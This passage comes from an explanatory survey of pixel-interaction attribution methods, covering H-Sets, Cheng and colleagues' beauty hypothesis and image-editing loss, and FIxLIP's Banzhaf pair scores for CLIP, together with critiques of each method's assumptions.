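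The paper's own method, H-Sets, scored highest on all eight combinations of network and dataset. It uses second derivatives to find pixels that interact and merges them into groups of up to 2,000 or 3,000 pixels. The paper defines the Harsanyi dividend, but the group score it computes adds up absolute gradient changes over random subsets, without the dividend's alternating signs. This score is a substitute for the Harsanyi effect of the network's output, because it can't be negative and a Harsanyi effect can.

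*Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) applies MoXI's approach to object detection as well as classification. It uses Shapley values and interactions to explain both where a detector places the box around an object and which class it assigns.

### Attractive photographs and strong interactions

Cheng and colleagues used group effects to study visual beauty. A concept, in their work, is a group of regions with an interaction effect. They proposed that attractive images make a neural network strengthen its salient concepts and discard inessential ones, reasoning that orderly images take less mental effort to process. They excluded forms of beauty tied to survival or reproduction, such as facial attractiveness, and used a network trained to classify objects as a stand-in for the brain.

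Testing this directly would mean computing I(S) for every group and comparing the large effects with the small ones. Cheng and colleagues divided each image into a 28×28 grid, and its 784 cells form too many groups to compute every effect. They instead used the marginal contribution Δf(i, L) = f(L∪{i}) − f(L), which is the sum of the effects of all groups that contain cell i and otherwise only cells in L. They treated a large contribution as a sign of salient groups and a small one as a sign that only inessential groups were present.

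This inference can fail because effects can cancel. In the earlier network where either an eye or a nose was enough, the eye had an effect of 4 and the pair had an effect of −4. When the nose is already present, the eye's marginal contribution is therefore 0, although both effects are strong. A large contribution can also be the sum of many weak effects.

In a second substitution, Cheng and colleagues replaced the network's output with a vector of features from a late layer. A single output gives little guidance on how to change an image, whereas a feature vector provides a gradient for each of its many numbers. The marginal contribution is then also a vector, and they measured its size, ‖Δf(i, L)‖, which has no sign and doesn't refer to any class. A cell that changes the features a lot counts as important even if it makes the correct class less likely, so the experiments didn't measure Harsanyi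 effects on a classification score.

Cheng and colleagues compared attractive and unattractive photographs from two collections with human judgments of quality, AVA (Aesthetic Visual Analysis) and CUHK-PhotoQuality. They used the images with the highest and lowest scores from AVA. They ran both groups through VGG-16, computed the sizes of many marginal contributions, and subtracted one group's distribution from the other's. Large contributions were usually more common in the attractive photographs.

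The result fits the hypothesis, but its strength is hard to tell because the paper plots the differences without a significance test. There are also simpler explanations. For example, highly rated photographs probably tend to have a sharp, well-lit subject, which would produce strong features in a network trained to recognize objects. Comparing photographs with the same subject, contrast and sharpness would help separate the effect of beauty from that of clarity.

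In the other comparison, Cheng and colleagues blurred images to remove noise and assumed, without using judgments of beauty, that this made the images more attractive. They found more small contributions after blurring. Blurring removes fine detail, so we would expect weaker responses whether or not people prefer the blurred images.

### Editing photographs with a network

If the hypothesis is right, strengthening large contributions and weakening small ones should make a photograph more attractive. Cheng and colleagues classified the largest 15% of contributions as salient and the smallest 60% as inessential, and edited images to lower the loss

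Loss = average inessential ‖Δf‖ − α · average salient ‖Δf‖

with α = 8 for VGG-16 and α = 10 for ResNet-18. They averaged over several sizes of the visible set L, up to half of the cells.

An edit can lower the loss simply by making the network respond more strongly to everything, because the loss doesn't require the inessential contributions to shrink. Suppose inessential contributions average 1 and salient ones average 10. With α = 8, the loss is 1 − 80 = −79. Doubling every contribution lowers it to 2 − 160 = −158, although the ratio between the two averages stays the same.

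The edits change only the photograph, while the network stays fixed. To avoid adding new objects or edges, Cheng and colleagues allowed four kinds of adjustment:

- **Hue** shifts along the color circle by a limited amount.
- **Saturation** and **brightness** change separately, each within its normal range.
- **Sharpness** changes by moving each pixel toward a blurred copy of the image or away from it.

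The strength of each adjustment fades with distance from a central point. An edge detector keeps the adjustment from crossing an object's outline, so a change to the sky next to a bird doesn't spread to the bird's head. Gradient descent then finds the strength at each point.

Cheng and colleagues judged the revised images more attractive, with richer gradations of color and often a sharper foreground against a more blurred background. The evidence for this improvement is their own impression of pictures they selected. No viewers rated the revisions, and the supplement adds only proofs and more example images.

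The blurred background also depends on how many cells the researchers chose to leave visible when measuring contributions. When they penalized contributions measured with 10% or 20% of the cells visible, the edits tended to sharpen the foreground and blur the background, a familiar style in photography. With 80% or 90% visible, the edits tended to do the opposite. Cheng and colleagues argue that large visible sets mix too many effects and reflect the background more than the object. That is a reason to prefer small sets, but the hypothesis itself doesn't specify a size.

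They say the results support the hypothesis "to some extent" and that it needs further verification. In a convincing test, people would choose between the original, the revision and a version with an ordinary boost to contrast and saturation, without knowing which was which.

### Linking image patches to words

Pair scores are more clearly useful when images have captions. CLIP turns an image and a text into two vectors and measures their similarity by the cosine of the angle between them. If a picture shows a cat and a banana and the caption names both, Shapley values can't show whether CLIP links each object to its own word or to the other object's word. They had the same limitation in the earlier example, where four regions worked in two pairs.

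Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, introduced FIxLIP to show such links. It approximates CLIP's similarity score by a constant, a score e_i for each patch or word, and a score e_ij for each pair:

f̂(M) = e_0 + Σ_{i ∈ M} e_i + Σ_{{i,j} ⊆ M} e_ij

where M is the set of visible patches and words. The scores minimize

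Σ_M p^{|M|} (1 − p)^{n − |M|} · [ f(M) − f̂(M) ]²

The weight is the probability of drawing M if each part stays visible with probability p. At p = 0.5, all masked inputs count equally and the result is the Faith-Banzhaf index. A higher p gives more weight to inputs with little masking, which are closer to CLIP's training data.

The choice of p determines how much of the larger groups' effects each pair's score includes. For the dog's head, where the eye and nose have an effect of 1.0 and the triple has an effect of 1.2, the eye-nose score would be 1.0 + 1.2p. This is 1.36 at p = 0.3, 1.6 at p = 0.5 and 1.84 at p = 0.7. As p approaches 0, the score approaches the true Harsanyi effect. FIxLIP's pair scores are the Harsanyi effects of the approximation f̂, and they equal CLIP's Harsanyi effects only if CLIP has no effects of three or more parts.

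Fitting takes less computation with CLIP because the model encodes images and texts separately. Pairing 1,000 masked images with 1,000 masked captions gives a million similarity scores from only 2,000 encodings. The scores are not independent, since each masked image appears in a thousand of them. In the worst case, they estimate the approximation error about as precisely as 500 independent scores would. Baniecki and colleagues found that running the network became more than 20 times faster and the whole explanation about 5 times faster.

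### What pair scores add

Baniecki and colleagues tested whether explanations link words to the right objects. They joined four ImageNet photographs into one image and wrote captions naming one to four of the objects. Their measure is the share of the total absolute strength that comes from positive scores between a word and its own object and negative scores between a word and the other objects. The table gives averages over 500 inputs for a version of CLIP with 49 patches. Grad-ECLIP is a heat-map method for CLIP, and XCLIP is a gradient-based method that scores only pairs of a patch and a word.

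| Method | One object named | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| XCLIP | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, p = 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| FIxLIP with Shapley weights | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

With four objects, the heat map barely beats the random baseline of 0.25. This is almost unavoidable, because a single score can mark a patch as important but can't link it to a particular word. The test confirms that pair scores supply this missing information. It is weaker evidence that the scores describe CLIP correctly, because it assumes that CLIP makes the right links. An explanation that accurately showed a wrong link would score lower.

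XCLIP led with several objects, but not when Baniecki and colleagues tested how well explanations predict CLIP's response to masking. They used each explanation to find the sets of patches and words with the highest and lowest similarity in 1,000 captioned photographs. FIxLIP found better sets than XCLIP and the single-score methods. Baniecki and colleagues say XCLIP did poorly because it omits individual effects and pairs within the image or within the caption.

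With pair scores, the best set can also lose members as it grows, whereas with single scores the best set of ten parts always contains the best set of nine. In one photograph, FIxLIP dropped a child's face and the word "child" from the set when it added a man, a pizza and the words for them.

One example shows how a pair score can reveal a mistake behind a correct match. The caption mentioned a doll hanging between two parking meters, and the strongest interaction was between the word "doll" and an image patch containing the printed word "dollar". A heat map might have highlighted the same patch and word without showing that CLIP connected them. Masking the printed word and checking whether "doll" still raises the similarity would test this explanation.

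Larger images require a further shortcut. With 196 patches and 30 words there are 25,425 pairs, so Baniecki and colleagues often keep only the 72 parts with the strongest single scores, which leaves 2,556 pairs. A part whose positive and negative interactions cancel may have a single score near zero and be excluded before the method examines its pairs. The CLIP tests in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* showed that the fitting has since improved.

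FIxLIP is still restricted to pairs. In a photograph of a clock, it detected strong links between the caption's word "town" and two image patches that each contained part of a printed word. Baniecki and colleagues suspect an interaction among the two patches and the word. Computing the true Harsanyi effect of that triple would take eight runs of CLIP.
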